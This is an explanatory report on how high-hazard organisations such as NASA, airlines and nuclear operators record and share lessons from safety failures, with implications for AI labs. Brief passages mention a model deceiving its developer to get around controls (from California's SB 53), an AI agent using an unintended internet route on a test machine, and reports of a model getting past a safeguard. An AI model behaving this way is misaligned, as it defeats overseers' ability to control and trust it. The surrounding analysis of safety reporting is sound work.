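# Central and team-level records of safety failures: lessons from aerospace and other high-hazard fields for AI labs

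## What is a record of safety failures, and what does centralising it mean?

Organisations that run hazardous technology record what has gone wrong so that people who were not there can avoid repeating it. Space agencies, airlines and nuclear operators have done this for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now have their own failures to record. An organisation with dozens of teams has to choose whether each team keeps its own record, every team reports to a shared one, or it combines the two.

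The choice matters because one team can run into a problem that another has already solved. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with flight-software engineers at a national space research centre. The most experienced of them described a call from a distressed project manager whose satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault at once because somebody had fixed it three months earlier, but the fix had not reached the satellite project. A shared record might have prevented that call, but the satellite team might equally never have opened the entry about the fault.

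### Failures, near misses, postmortems and lessons

A safety failure is an event in which a system or safeguard did not do what safety required, whether or not harm followed. A near miss is a safety failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. A postmortem is a written review of a failure, its causes and the changes needed in response. A lesson learned is a statement, based on a past event, of what others should do differently.

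An example from air traffic shows how these differ. A pilot about to land sees a danger on the runway, abandons the landing and climbs away, which pilots call a go-around. The climb brings the aircraft too close to another that is taking off on a runway at right angles to the first. This loss of separation is a safety failure, and it is also a near miss because the aircraft did not touch. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a 2009 article on theories of safety by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, mentions near misses of this kind. A postmortem would establish that the pilot was right to climb and had no way of knowing about the departing aircraft. The lesson would then be that the airport should change how it times take-offs against landings. Somebody could also draw the lesson that pilots should look harder, but it would be a poor one, since the pilot lacked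 the information.

*Considerations for Implementing an Organizational Lessons Learned Process* (Fosshage, 2013), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes how organisations came to distinguish a lesson identified from a lesson learned. A lesson counts as learned only when other people have received and applied it, so a database entry that nobody has acted on is not yet a lesson learned. The review also separates lessons from incident reports, which explain the circumstances of a failure without recommending a remedy, and from alerts, which warn others about a particular part or technology. Organisations that store all of these together tend to get duplicate entries and poor search results, because the different kinds of record do not share a structure.

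Near misses are harder to identify, because somebody has to judge what might have happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the stages that lead to harm. A hazard is a dangerous condition in a system. It becomes a situation once something outside the system can come into contact with it. An event may then follow that causes harm, or that could have but didn't. In an AI lab, a test machine with an unintended route to the internet would be a hazard, and running an AI agent on that machine would create a situation. If the agent used the route but reached nothing of value, that would be a near miss.

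Agencies define safety events differently. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) lists the official terms side by side. NASA's "close call" covers an event with less than $20,000 of damage, or an injury that needs no more than first aid, provided that a worst-case estimate makes it a potential mishap. (According to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025), the agency was about to replace the rules that contain this definition, so the threshold may have changed.) The term "incident" is more confusing, because NASA uses it for any mishap or close call, including fatal accidents, while the US Air Force uses it for injury or damage too slight to meet the criteria for reporting a mishap. A combined count of the two agencies' incidents would therefore be meaningless.

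AI law has the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53 mostly requires harm too, but it includes one kind of event that can happen before any harm does: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". A lab that recorded only what these definitions oblige it to report would therefore leave out most of its near misses. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them as part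 of their normal monitoring.

### What a record can do

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues divide learning from failure into four steps: gathering, documenting, sharing and applying lessons. In the air traffic example, gathering means noticing the lost separation and working out why it happened. Documenting means writing this down in a form that people will still understand in five years. Sharing means getting the lesson to other airports with crossing runways, and applying it means that at least one of them changes its procedures.

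A record does the second step and helps with the third, but someone or something must first notice the failure, and organisations depend on people for much of this. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in commercial cloud services for generative AI in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If those people had found reporting tedious or risky, a good part of the record would have been missing, however well designed the database was. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore asks AI deployers for reporting channels that take little effort and protected routes for staff to escalate concerns.

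Researchers know least about the last step. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues found plenty of published advice on running reviews and writing them up, but little on how engineers apply the results, and no conclusive evidence that the effects last. The usual suggestion is to turn each lesson into a task with an owner. This is sensible, but applying the lessons then depends on whoever checks that the owners finish their tasks, rather than on the record.

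### Three decisions inside one word

Centralising a record may refer to where an organisation stores reports, who can read them, or who must act on them. The organisation can decide each of these separately. NASA, for instance, keeps an agency-wide database of lessons, but storing lessons in one place does not by itself oblige any project to use them.

Access to records often stays restricted even when they are stored centrally. Fosshage points out that need-to-know rules at a national security laboratory can forbid sharing the details a reader would need to see that an old lesson fits a new situation. He proposes removing or aggregating details until the record is safe to circulate, which works only if enough remains for the reader to see that the lesson applies. An AI lab would face a similar problem with any report that explains how a model got past a safeguard still in use.

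Letting more people read the record can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, and noted that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer a report to someone they expect to fine them for it. Wei and Heim studied reporting to governments, but an engineer has much the same reason to stay quiet if their manager reads the failure record before deciding on promotions.

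The decision that organisations probably forget most easily is who must act on a report. Escalation means passing a report to people with the authority to stop or change the activity, and a report can sit in a central store for months without anyone escalating it. Sometimes that authority belongs with the people closest to the danger. On an American aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because aborting almost always leaves everyone safer and there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport with crossing runways, a pilot who aborts a landing removes one hazard but may create another. Pilots still need to be free to abort, but only someone who can see the whole airport can redesign the procedures to make aborting safe.

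Separating these decisions makes the four common arrangements easier to tell apart. A team-local record is one that a team keeps and other teams do not routinely see. A central record is a single record for the whole organisation, and every team reports to it. In a two-tier record, teams keep full local records and pass selected reports to a central one. In a federated record, reports stay in local stores, but staff can search them all at once.

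| Arrangement | Where reports sit | Who can usually read them | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-local | With the team that had the failure | That team, and outsiders who know to ask | The team |
| Central | In one store for the organisation | All staff, or a cleared group | Whoever has the duty by rule; without a rule, possibly nobody |
| Two-tier | Full reports with the team, selected ones in a central store | The team reads everything; others read the selection | The team repairs its own system; a central office handles what it receives |
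| Federated | In the teams' own stores, under a common search | Anyone with search rights | The team, unless a rule gives someone else the duty |

Only the storage column follows from the definitions. The other two describe usual practice, which can vary. For example, an organisation could store every report with its team and still require the team to phone a safety office within the hour.

Each of the two mixed arrangements has a weakness. In a two-tier record, someone in each team decides which reports to pass up, without being able to see whether other teams have had the same minor fault. A federated record avoids this selection, but its common search is useful only if the teams follow a reporting standard with common terms. Otherwise, a search for "incident" will return fatal accidents from one team and scratched paint from another. Wei and Heim use "federated" for a regime in which government,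 industry and non-profit bodies all adopt a single reporting standard.

### High-reliability organisations

Much of the thinking about how to learn from failure comes from the study of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations and are expected to avoid serious accidents over long periods. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review for the mining industry, traces the idea to the 1980s, when Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied how US air traffic control, an American electricity company and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers could run nearly free of error for so long.

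Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how high-hazard organisations differ from most others. Most organisations learn by trial and error, which is reasonable when failures do little harm. An organisation cannot rely on trial and error when one major failure would do more harm than its lesson is worth. It has to learn from other sources, most obviously near misses and other people's accidents, and this is the main theoretical reason for keeping a good record of both.

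Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the research into five habits, which the Sustainable Minerals Institute summarises. Such organisations track small failures, resist oversimplified explanations, stay alert to daily operations, maintain their ability to recover, and let whoever has the expertise make decisions. Two of these habits bear directly on records, but they favour different arrangements. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* takes resisting simple explanations to mean treating every failure as systemic, so that even a small one holds lessons for the whole organisation, which favours a record everyone can read. Letting experts decide favours the team on the spot, though Leveson and colleagues reply that people there often lack the information they need about the rest of the system. If so, the two habits are compatible only if the organisation gets that information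 to the team before the team has to decide.

Their larger objection is that the theory confuses reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either without the other. Nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design, for example, have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

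The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its landing legs, and the movement produced spurious electrical signals, which engineers knew were normal. As specified, the onboard software treated these signals as evidence that the craft had landed, and it shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

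This is why a safety failure is defined by what safety required rather than by the specification. If each team on the lander had carefully logged every departure from specification, neither log would have shown this fault, and merging them would not have revealed it. To catch such a fault, the teams would also have had to record expected quirks and assumptions, and someone would have had to read the two lists together.

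Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the practices would work elsewhere. The researchers who studied these organisations chose ones with good safety records and credited their practices, without showing that the practices were the cause. The organisations also had the advantages of nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, technology that changed slowly and, on aircraft carriers in peacetime, the option of cancelling flights in bad weather. Charles Perrow's rival theory of normal accidents holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Leveson and colleagues object that several industries he placed in this class, including commercial aviation, have very low accident rates. Hopkins goes further in *Issues in safety science*, concluding that Perrow's theory fails to explain any real accident.

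Hopkins is nearly as critical of high-reliability organisations, which he has described as existing more in theory than in the real world. The Sustainable Minerals Institute cites a search of almost 1,500 papers that found much about the theory, little about how to apply it and even less about whether it works over time. So the label is best taken as describing what others expect of an organisation, and its actual habits still need to be examined. For example, Anandayuvaraj and colleagues chose the space research centre because they expected its engineers to be exemplary at learning from failure.

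## What happens when lessons stay with the team that learned them?

A team that records its own failures can usually avoid repeating them, but other teams that work with the same hazard stay exposed, often without knowing that anyone has encountered it before. Two American accidents of the 1970s are well-documented examples, although in both cases the warning had reached more than one team.

### TWA Flight 514

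On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was heading for Washington National Airport when high crosswinds stopped landings there, and the captain diverted to Dulles. The Dulles controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 nautical miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew immediately began descending to 1,800 feet. The plane hit Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 miles short of the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

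The crew's chart showed the approach in two views. The side view covered only the last few miles and gave 1,800 feet, while the overhead view gave 3,400 feet as the minimum on a route further out. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent but decided it did not apply, because he was not on that route and the controller had cleared him. He believed controllers would not clear a flight until its path was free of obstructions. The controller expected the crew to follow the altitudes on the chart.

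In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that this ambiguity had been reported years earlier. The US Air Force raised it in 1967 with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a notice about the misunderstanding, promising to add its contents to their handbooks. It cancelled the notice the following June, and was still exchanging letters with the Air Force when Flight 514 crashed.

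The most specific warning came about six weeks before the crash. In January 1974, an airline had set up a scheme that let its pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment. The NTSB did not name the airline, but the FAA's *Boeing 727-231* identifies it as United. In October, a crew used the scheme to report that they had flown the same approach to Dulles and descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out. They landed safely and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the chart afterwards.

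When United investigated, its representative spoke to the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future clear flights for this approach about 30 miles out, and would watch them on radar if other duties allowed. The airline also went through the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for the approach" generally left them on their own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

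United's notice did not go to TWA's crews. United's understanding with the tower did not protect them either, because the controller cleared Flight 514 for its approach at 44 miles. If he had waited until 30 miles, an aircraft descending at the same rate would still have been above 5,000 feet over the mountain. About half an hour before the crash, another airliner's pilot received a similar clearance and asked about his altitude. The controller told him and offered him a radar-guided approach, and he landed without trouble, but the exchange solved the problem only for that flight.

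The FAA later wrote that the accident might not have happened if United had shared its findings more widely or reported them to the FAA. Telling other airlines seems more likely to have helped. The FAA had been hearing about the problem for seven years, and the NTSB criticised it for failing to respond, so another report might have changed little. A notice to TWA's pilots would not have depended on the FAA and would have directly contradicted the captain's belief. Even a warning to TWA might not have been enough, because a warning that reaches an airline does not necessarily reach its pilots. TWA had known about the ambiguity since 1970, and one of its crews was still misled by it.

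### Three Mile Island

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, another plant had run into the same problem. The lesson reached the company that had built both reactors but got no further.

The problem was a misleading instrument reading. A reactor of this type holds its cooling water under high pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controls that pressure with a cushion of steam at the top. If a relief valve at the top of the tank sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure falls, but water surges into the tank and the water level there rises. Operators who go by that level will think the system is too full when it is losing water. They may then turn down the emergency pumps that are replacing the lost water.

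This happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes in its introduction how the event began. The steam generators lost their water supply, the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve that then failed to close. According to the President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the rising level. They closed off the stuck valve after about 20 minutes. The plant had been running at only 9% of full power, and nothing serious came of it.

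Both Babcock & Wilcox and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated the Davis-Besse event, but the President's Commission found that neither told other plants what their operators should do in such an event. At Babcock & Wilcox, the people who understood the danger worked in a different department from those who could warn customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, an account openly hostile to the company, an engineer called Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company alert its customers. In this account, a colleague in Nuclear Services, the department responsible for training and procedures, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well.

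In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis, sent the licensing manager a stronger memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978). He was seriously concerned that operators might stop the injection too early, and said it was mandatory to keep the flow at full strength until the pumps could make up for the reactor's heat.

Thirteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island. The plant was running at 97% of full power, according to the commission's account, which a local campaign group has reposted as *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) describes what followed. A relief valve stuck open, but the control room's indicator showed the position of the valve's switch, not the valve itself. The operators had been trained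 not to overfill the reactor. The water level dropped until it exposed the core, and the accident destroyed a billion-dollar unit.

Carroll adds that the plant had had repeated trouble with the same equipment and that critics had already faulted the operators' training. Herman Dieckamp, the utility's president, said afterwards that "the inadequacies of that experience feedback loop" had helped make the plant vulnerable. The industry responded by founding an institute to circulate such lessons.

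Scattered records were only part of the problem. A central record would have sent the Davis-Besse report to the reactor's maker and the regulator, and both already had the facts. Nobody had a clear duty to turn those facts into instructions for operators, and the department that could have done so did not think it necessary. The department's reasoning also shows how easily people underrate a near miss when they judge it by its outcome. A record that ranked events by damage would have put Davis-Besse near the bottom, yet the same mistake at Three Mile Island left about eleven times as much heat to remove as at Davis-Besse, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, roughly in proportion to the power at which it was running.

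### The space research centre

Both warnings had to pass from one company to another, but lessons can also get stuck within a single department, as Anandayuvaraj and colleagues found at the space research centre. The department develops flight software, supports about 15 space missions and is the contact point for software quality in safety-critical space systems. The lead researcher interviewed ten of its engineers, some with a few years' experience and one with more than twenty. The researchers also used five pilot interviews at four other organisations, in industries such as defence, healthcare and car manufacturing, to check whether the findings applied elsewhere.

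Two analysts independently wrote 343 short notes on the transcripts of five of the ten interviews from the centre, then sorted the notes under 58 codes, or topic labels. To test the codes, each analyst separately applied them to the same transcript, and they agreed 92% of the time. One analyst then coded the remaining interviews from the centre while the other coded the pilots. New topics had stopped appearing by the eighth interview, which was the third at the centre.

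All ten engineers said the department had no formal process for reflecting on failures, and all ten had run into the same kinds of failure more than once. Eight described documentation of lessons as ad hoc, and half said the lessons were not written down at all. Several did not distinguish a lesson from a repair, and one of them said the lesson from an issue was to fix it. Five applied past lessons when they happened to remember a similar case or knew where to look.

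In practice, the department relied largely on one person's memory for its record of failures. Everyone named the same senior colleague as the person to ask, the engineer who had recognised the fault in the satellite that would not start. Junior staff liked being able to knock on a door and get an answer. But this arrangement depends on people staying, and six of the ten described knowledge that was lost when colleagues left. One engineer joined shortly before her senior colleague moved on, leaving her to do the work alone with no experience of it.

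The engineers said they hadn't done better partly because they were all short of time and project budgets ended before anybody could review what had gone wrong. Some thought that coding guidelines, tests and peer review already prevented repeated mistakes. Others believed that software mistakes were easier to correct than hardware mistakes, for which other institutes at the centre did keep a knowledge base of typical faults. One engineer disagreed, pointing out that approval for a software update on the space station can take six months to a year.

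The department already had access to a central store, a software engineering wiki run by the organisation, to which the senior colleague had contributed lessons. Most of the others knew little about it, and one engineer told the interviewer that no lessons page or database existed. Those who had tried the wikis complained that the search was bad and that they could find a page only if somebody sent them the link. The senior colleague also described questionnaires for reviewing failures and for applying lessons at the design stage, but no other interviewee mentioned them, and he admitted that people did not always use them. The study therefore does not show that a central store would have prevented the repeats. At most it suggests that a store will do little if people don't know about it, can't search it and have no duty to open it.

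Written lessons did help when they were close at hand, as with two modest documents, each written by a team for itself. One was a guideline on what to do and what to avoid, which the group wrote after a recurring problem. Later recruits followed it, and the problem did not come back. The other was a set of notes that saved another engineer on the team a lot of time.

The pilot interviews had similar findings. At one car company, teams recorded follow-up tasks in a wiki or an email, and the interviewee did not know whether anyone checked that the tasks got done.

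The study covers one department and relies on engineers' accounts of their own work, so it cannot show how often failures recurred or what they cost. Two of the ten interviewees co-authored the paper. They did no interviewing or coding, but they supplied the list of potential interviewees and checked the findings. The pilot interviewees were mostly people the researchers could easily reach. But employees usually have reason to make their employer look good, so if anything, such an unflattering result is more believable. The bigger limitation is that the researchers had no department with a well-kept record for comparison.

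### An oil company that left safety to its sites

Organizations that keep lessons local often keep decisions local too, and local decision-making may do more harm. In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo report on an oil and gas company they studied in 2016 and 2017 by sitting in on meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. The company's central safety experts wrote guidelines, which each operating unit turned into its own standards. Each unit's safety manager reported to the general manager responsible for its production, and the central experts could advise the units but not overrule them. The paper describes three events.

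The first concerned two production facilities with the same kind of safety system, which pumped a protective fluid. One had two pumps and needed one to work, while the other had three and needed two. Both had to take their spare pump out for repair. Staff at the two-pump facility decided that this raised the risk, analysed it, and paid for a temporary external supply. Staff at the other decided that nothing had changed, because the remaining pumps could still meet the demand, and carried on for almost two months without extra protection. The regulator noticed the difference when it inspected both sites, and shut the second one down until the company had either repaired the pump or assessed the risk.

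The second event was a fire. A company standard required certain onshore well operations to separate out the gas and burn it off safely in a flare. One production unit had too few flares, so it approved its own exception to release the gas into the air. Its own team assessed the risk and relied on workers with portable gas detectors to stop the job if gas built up. The unit approved three such exceptions within two months, and no one consulted the experts who wrote the standard. During one of these operations, nobody monitored the gas, and after two hours a gas cloud caught fire and severely injured two operators.

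The third event ended better. Before maintenance shutdowns, crews were loosening and replacing the bolts on pipe joints one at a time while the pipes were still under pressure. Senior managers, worried about maintenance in general, asked a central safety expert to look for bad news. The expert found that the company's procedure for this work left out important requirements of the published engineering standard. The managers suspended the practice immediately, even though this disrupted maintenance schedules at high cost.

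Monteiro and colleagues conclude that safety needs more central control and more independence from production. Their three selected cases support part of this by showing how a local decision can go wrong when the people making it have too little expertise and are under pressure to produce. The fire in particular is hard to explain without that pressure. The cases can't show how often this happens, or that a centralised company would have done better. The researchers chose this company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and they were looking for examples of the harm they expected.

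Some details also weaken the argument against decentralisation. The staff who took the cautious decision about their pumps worked under the same decentralised structure as those who did not. A technical department above the operating units issued the faulty bolting procedure, and the units all applied it without question, so in this case central standard-setting spread the mistake.

The study is about who has the authority to decide, and a shared failure record would have helped with only some of the problems it describes. Staff at the facility that the regulator shut down might have learned something from the other site's risk analysis, but the team that released the gas already had the relevant standard and set it aside. A shared record of advice could also have been useful, because site staff who disliked one central safety office's answer sometimes asked another office. The experts had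 to meet informally to avoid contradicting each other.

Leaving safety to the sites can also leave gaps in the central record. Monteiro and colleagues cite the Japanese inquiry into the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, which found that the risk of a severe accident had never appeared on the operator's list of risks. The company explained that the department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety, so the records of the company's central risk meetings were not supposed to include it.

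### What local records do well

The best reason to keep lessons close to the team is that much of what people learn from a failure is hard to write down. Carroll, who studied incident investigations in nuclear and chemical plants, argues that most problems involve knowledge that is local and partly tacit, which means people hold it as skill or judgement and may not be able to explain it. Readers elsewhere have to work out whether an old problem matches a new one, and often need an expert's help. The nuclear industry therefore attaches a contact name to virtually every new piece of information it circulates. Carroll compares a database entry to an advertisement, because readers usually have to telephone or visit the source to learn enough to use the information.

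He also cites research by Hansen, which found that a wide circle of acquaintances makes it easier to find new knowledge and to pass on simple facts. Complicated knowledge moves more slowly between people who barely know each other and needs a closer relationship. By this account, a central record should be better at passing on a warning such as "this valve can stick open" than the judgement an operator needs after the valve has stuck.

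Lessons can also weaken as they pass up to managers. Carroll found that the teams who investigated incidents at nuclear plants wanted to dig for causes, while their managers wanted recommendations that would fix the problem and restore control. Reports sometimes changed in negotiation before a manager would sign them, and recommendations came out weaker or were absorbed into other work. An organisation that keeps only the approved version loses whatever was negotiated away, so there is good reason to preserve the team's original account.

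Teams that keep their own lessons can also act on them faster. United sent its notice to its own pilots within about six weeks of the near miss, while the FAA had not settled the same question in seven years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FAA had to write rules for everyone and United only had to remind its own staff. But a central office also has far more problems to handle. According to Carroll, a typical nuclear plant in the early 2000s formally identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which it would have ignored a decade earlier. If all of these had to go through headquarters, the serious ones would be delayed too. Monteiro and colleagues accept that centralised structures have this drawback, because overloaded managers at the top slow decisions down.

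United's scheme also depended on pilots trusting the airline, which promised not to punish them or voluntarily pass on anything that could identify them. Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that fear of punishment had kept other reports of unsafe conditions from both the FAA and the airlines. Without the promise, the October crew might well have kept quiet, and United would have had no lesson to share. United could have kept its promise and still told people outside the airline what happened without naming the crew, as it did in outline in the notice to its own pilots.

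Teams can also pass on lessons through mentoring. A colleague who was there can describe how the fault looked before anyone understood it and, unlike a document, can ask questions. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues count the informal discussions and mentoring at the research centre among its strengths, and suggest supporting them with light structure instead of replacing them.

A team close to the work can still miss part of the problem, however. Carroll describes a heater fire at a chemical plant. The maintenance department had changed how it cleaned deposits from the heater's tubes and had never checked that the new method worked. Separately, the operators had changed the firing pattern, which moved the hottest spots away from the temperature sensors. It took both the leftover deposits and the undetected heat to cause the fire, and neither group understood the effects of its own change. An investigation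 team connected the two changes, and the plant introduced a process for considering the wider effects of local changes. Nuclear plants often draw such teams from several departments. Carroll notes that members take what they have learned back to their colleagues, so some lessons spread without a database.

All of this depends on people staying available. The research centre's engineers could do without a good record as long as their senior colleague worked nearby. A contact name in a database is likewise useful only while that person is still there to answer and remembers what happened.

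## Why did many NASA managers not use the agency's single record?

NASA has tried for more than thirty years to preserve lessons after the people who learned them leave. Its Lessons Learned Information System began on paper in 1992 and moved online two years later. It serves the whole agency, which consists of a headquarters and ten field centres that do most of the engineering and science. Project managers were supposed to use the system under NASA's rules, but in two surveys about ten years apart, only around one manager in five had used anything from it.

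### From an engineer's experience to a published lesson

NASA draws lessons from good experiences as well as bad ones. A lesson must matter to operations, be factually correct, and identify a specific design, process or decision that makes failure less likely or success more likely, according to GAO's *NASA* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. One lesson from Goddard Space Flight Center was to test unfolding parts early, because an early test of the Landsat 7 satellite's solar array had exposed problems that could have delayed the project.

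The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), an internal audit, describes the procedure NASA adopted in 2005 for recording lessons. Staff submit a lesson through a website or directly to a committee at their centre. The committee checks that the lesson is valid, with help from a subject expert if necessary, and adds a recommendation. Because the public can read the database, the manager who heads the committee then has the lesson cleared for export control, patents, legal matters and public affairs. A manager at headquarters reviews the lesson, and a curator uploads it.

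The committee should also pass the recommendation to the centre's corrective-action system, so that somebody makes the change, and add the lesson to the centre's standards and training.

NASA always had more than one record. Goddard kept a database for its own flight projects and sent approved lessons to the agency-wide system. The International Space Station programme also had a database. These databases were in effect a lower tier beneath the agency-wide system.

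NASA rewrote its rules for project managers three times between 2002 and 2007. The last version asked much less of them.

| Rules | Using past lessons | Contributing new ones |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 2001 | Throughout the project; consult the system before major milestones | Promptly, throughout the project |
| November 2002 | At the start of each process and during it; report at each major milestone on what the project had applied | At the end of planning and of implementation, and at other times as appropriate |
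| March 2005 | Programme managers to look for relevant lessons from earlier programmes | Throughout the project, for example at major milestones |
| March 2007 | Describe how the project will use lessons; no explicit duty to use the system | At the end of the project |

The auditors thought NASA would lose many of its lessons because of the 2007 change. Projects run for years and often change managers, so whoever writes up the lessons at the end may not have been there for the early mistakes. In February 2009 the chief engineer and the head of safety wrote to every centre asking teams to hold a workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work, while they still remembered it. The chief engineer later admitted that the letter had made no measurable difference.

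### The survey of 2001

Congress asked GAO to investigate after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in late 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter burned up because its navigation software used English units instead of metric ones. The designers of the other spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, left out the ability to send back data on its own condition during the descent, although NASA had learned how important such data was during critical events after the failure of Mars Observer, launched in 1992. The omission is probably one reason why the investigators could name only a most probable cause for the lander's loss.

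GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) is based on an online questionnaire sent to every programme and project manager at the agency. The corrected list had 192 managers, who oversaw about 240 programmes and projects. By mid-July 2001, 115 of them had sent usable answers, a response rate of 60%.

Of those who answered, 27% had not heard of the system before the questionnaire. In the previous two years, 45% had looked for lessons in it at least once and 22% had not, while most of the rest didn't know. Only 17.5%, or about 20 people, had applied a lesson they found there. Over the same two years, 23% had submitted a lesson and 43% had not.

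The managers knew the lessons of their own programmes and centres fairly well, but not those of other centres, which the system was supposed to share. They learned mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. More than half (58%) said that NASA's processes and systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. When GAO asked how to improve matters, their first choice was mentoring.

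These figures could have been different if the 40% of managers who didn't respond had done so. GAO thought this unlikely, because the respondents came from NASA's main divisions in about the same proportions as managers overall. But the respondents could still have been more interested in the system than other managers in their divisions. Managers who had never heard of it had less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, so actual use may have been lower.

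GAO also interviewed staff at headquarters and four centres. One official said it had taken about two weeks to review the lessons in the database, which then held more than 900. One project had read them all and attached the relevant ones to its plan. Another had sorted every lesson by technical discipline and given each specialist team the lessons in its field. Projects that took the rule seriously therefore had to spend a lot of staff time on it, with no assurance of finding anything useful.

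NASA was spending only $50,000 to $100,000 a year on the system at the time, and the system's administrator had other duties. The agency had paid about $135,000 for a redesign, then dropped it because the safety office considered the specification inadequate and could not afford to build the prototype. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy automatically emailed important lessons to its staff and had a coordinator at each site.

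NASA's *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database*, added to the database in October 2002, starts from the observation that projects were not meeting the formal requirement to document their lessons.

### Columbia and the problem-reporting databases

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that senior safety managers, and the managers responsible for the main parts of the shuttle, did not use the lessons system in making decisions. The board described the system as "strictly voluntary" for project managers. NASA's rules required managers to use it, so the board was presumably describing what happened in practice. The board also thought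 the system was much simpler to use than NASA's other databases, yet design engineers used it only occasionally, so making a record easy to use is not enough to get people to use it.

The lessons system held conclusions, and NASA kept the underlying fault reports in separate Problem Reporting and Corrective Action databases, which recorded each case in which something on the shuttle failed to meet a requirement. Centres and contractors had used these databases in different ways, so nobody could compare their entries. NASA had recently begun to combine them in a web-based system that anyone at the agency could search, but safety managers complained that it was slow and cumbersome, and only people with training seemed able to use it well. Only the most expert users could work with the section on waivers, which are formal permissions to fly with a requirement unmet.

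*Assessment of the NASA Space Shuttle Program's Problem Reporting and Corrective Action*, a technical study of these databases, found that they did support individual projects. This support relied on a large pool of experts and a mix of formal and informal databases, so NASA could lose much of the knowledge when staff left. The study recommended a system for the whole shuttle programme.

However, a combined system would not have filled the most serious gap, which was that the database left out some foam strikes on the shuttle's heat shield. Strikes went into the database only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies, and managers had not always done so. A search would therefore have found too few, however good the search tool. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam had come off the same part of the tank and hit a booster rocket. The managers who reviewed Columbia's readiness to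 fly did not discuss that strike.

The shuttle programme also kept a list of critical items, which shows how hard even a fairly complete record can be to manage. The list tracked 5,396 hazards, and 3,233 of the most serious ones had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board concluded that the programme had "a wealth of data tucked away in multiple databases" but no convenient way to use it in decisions.

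The board contrasted NASA with the two US Navy programmes responsible for submarine safety and for naval reactors. Each had a central technical authority that set safety requirements, collected lessons and used them to improve future designs. Since 1996, the reactor programme had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to the board, NASA had not used any of its past accidents to mentor new engineers or future managers. The board chose the Navy programmes because of their good safety records, so the comparison can't show that handling lessons this way produced those records. But in each Navy programme, the office that collected lessons could also change the safety requirements in response, which NASA's database managers could not do.

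### The audit of 2012

Nine years after the Columbia report, the Inspector General's auditors found much the same situation. They surveyed all 32 NASA flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and managers of 28 replied, 26 of them from science missions. Sixteen managers (57%) had used the system, but only six of those thought it useful. The other ten said it had contributed nothing to their projects. Twelve (43%) had submitted lessons. Only ten knew that a rule required them to, and some of those ten said they had not complied.

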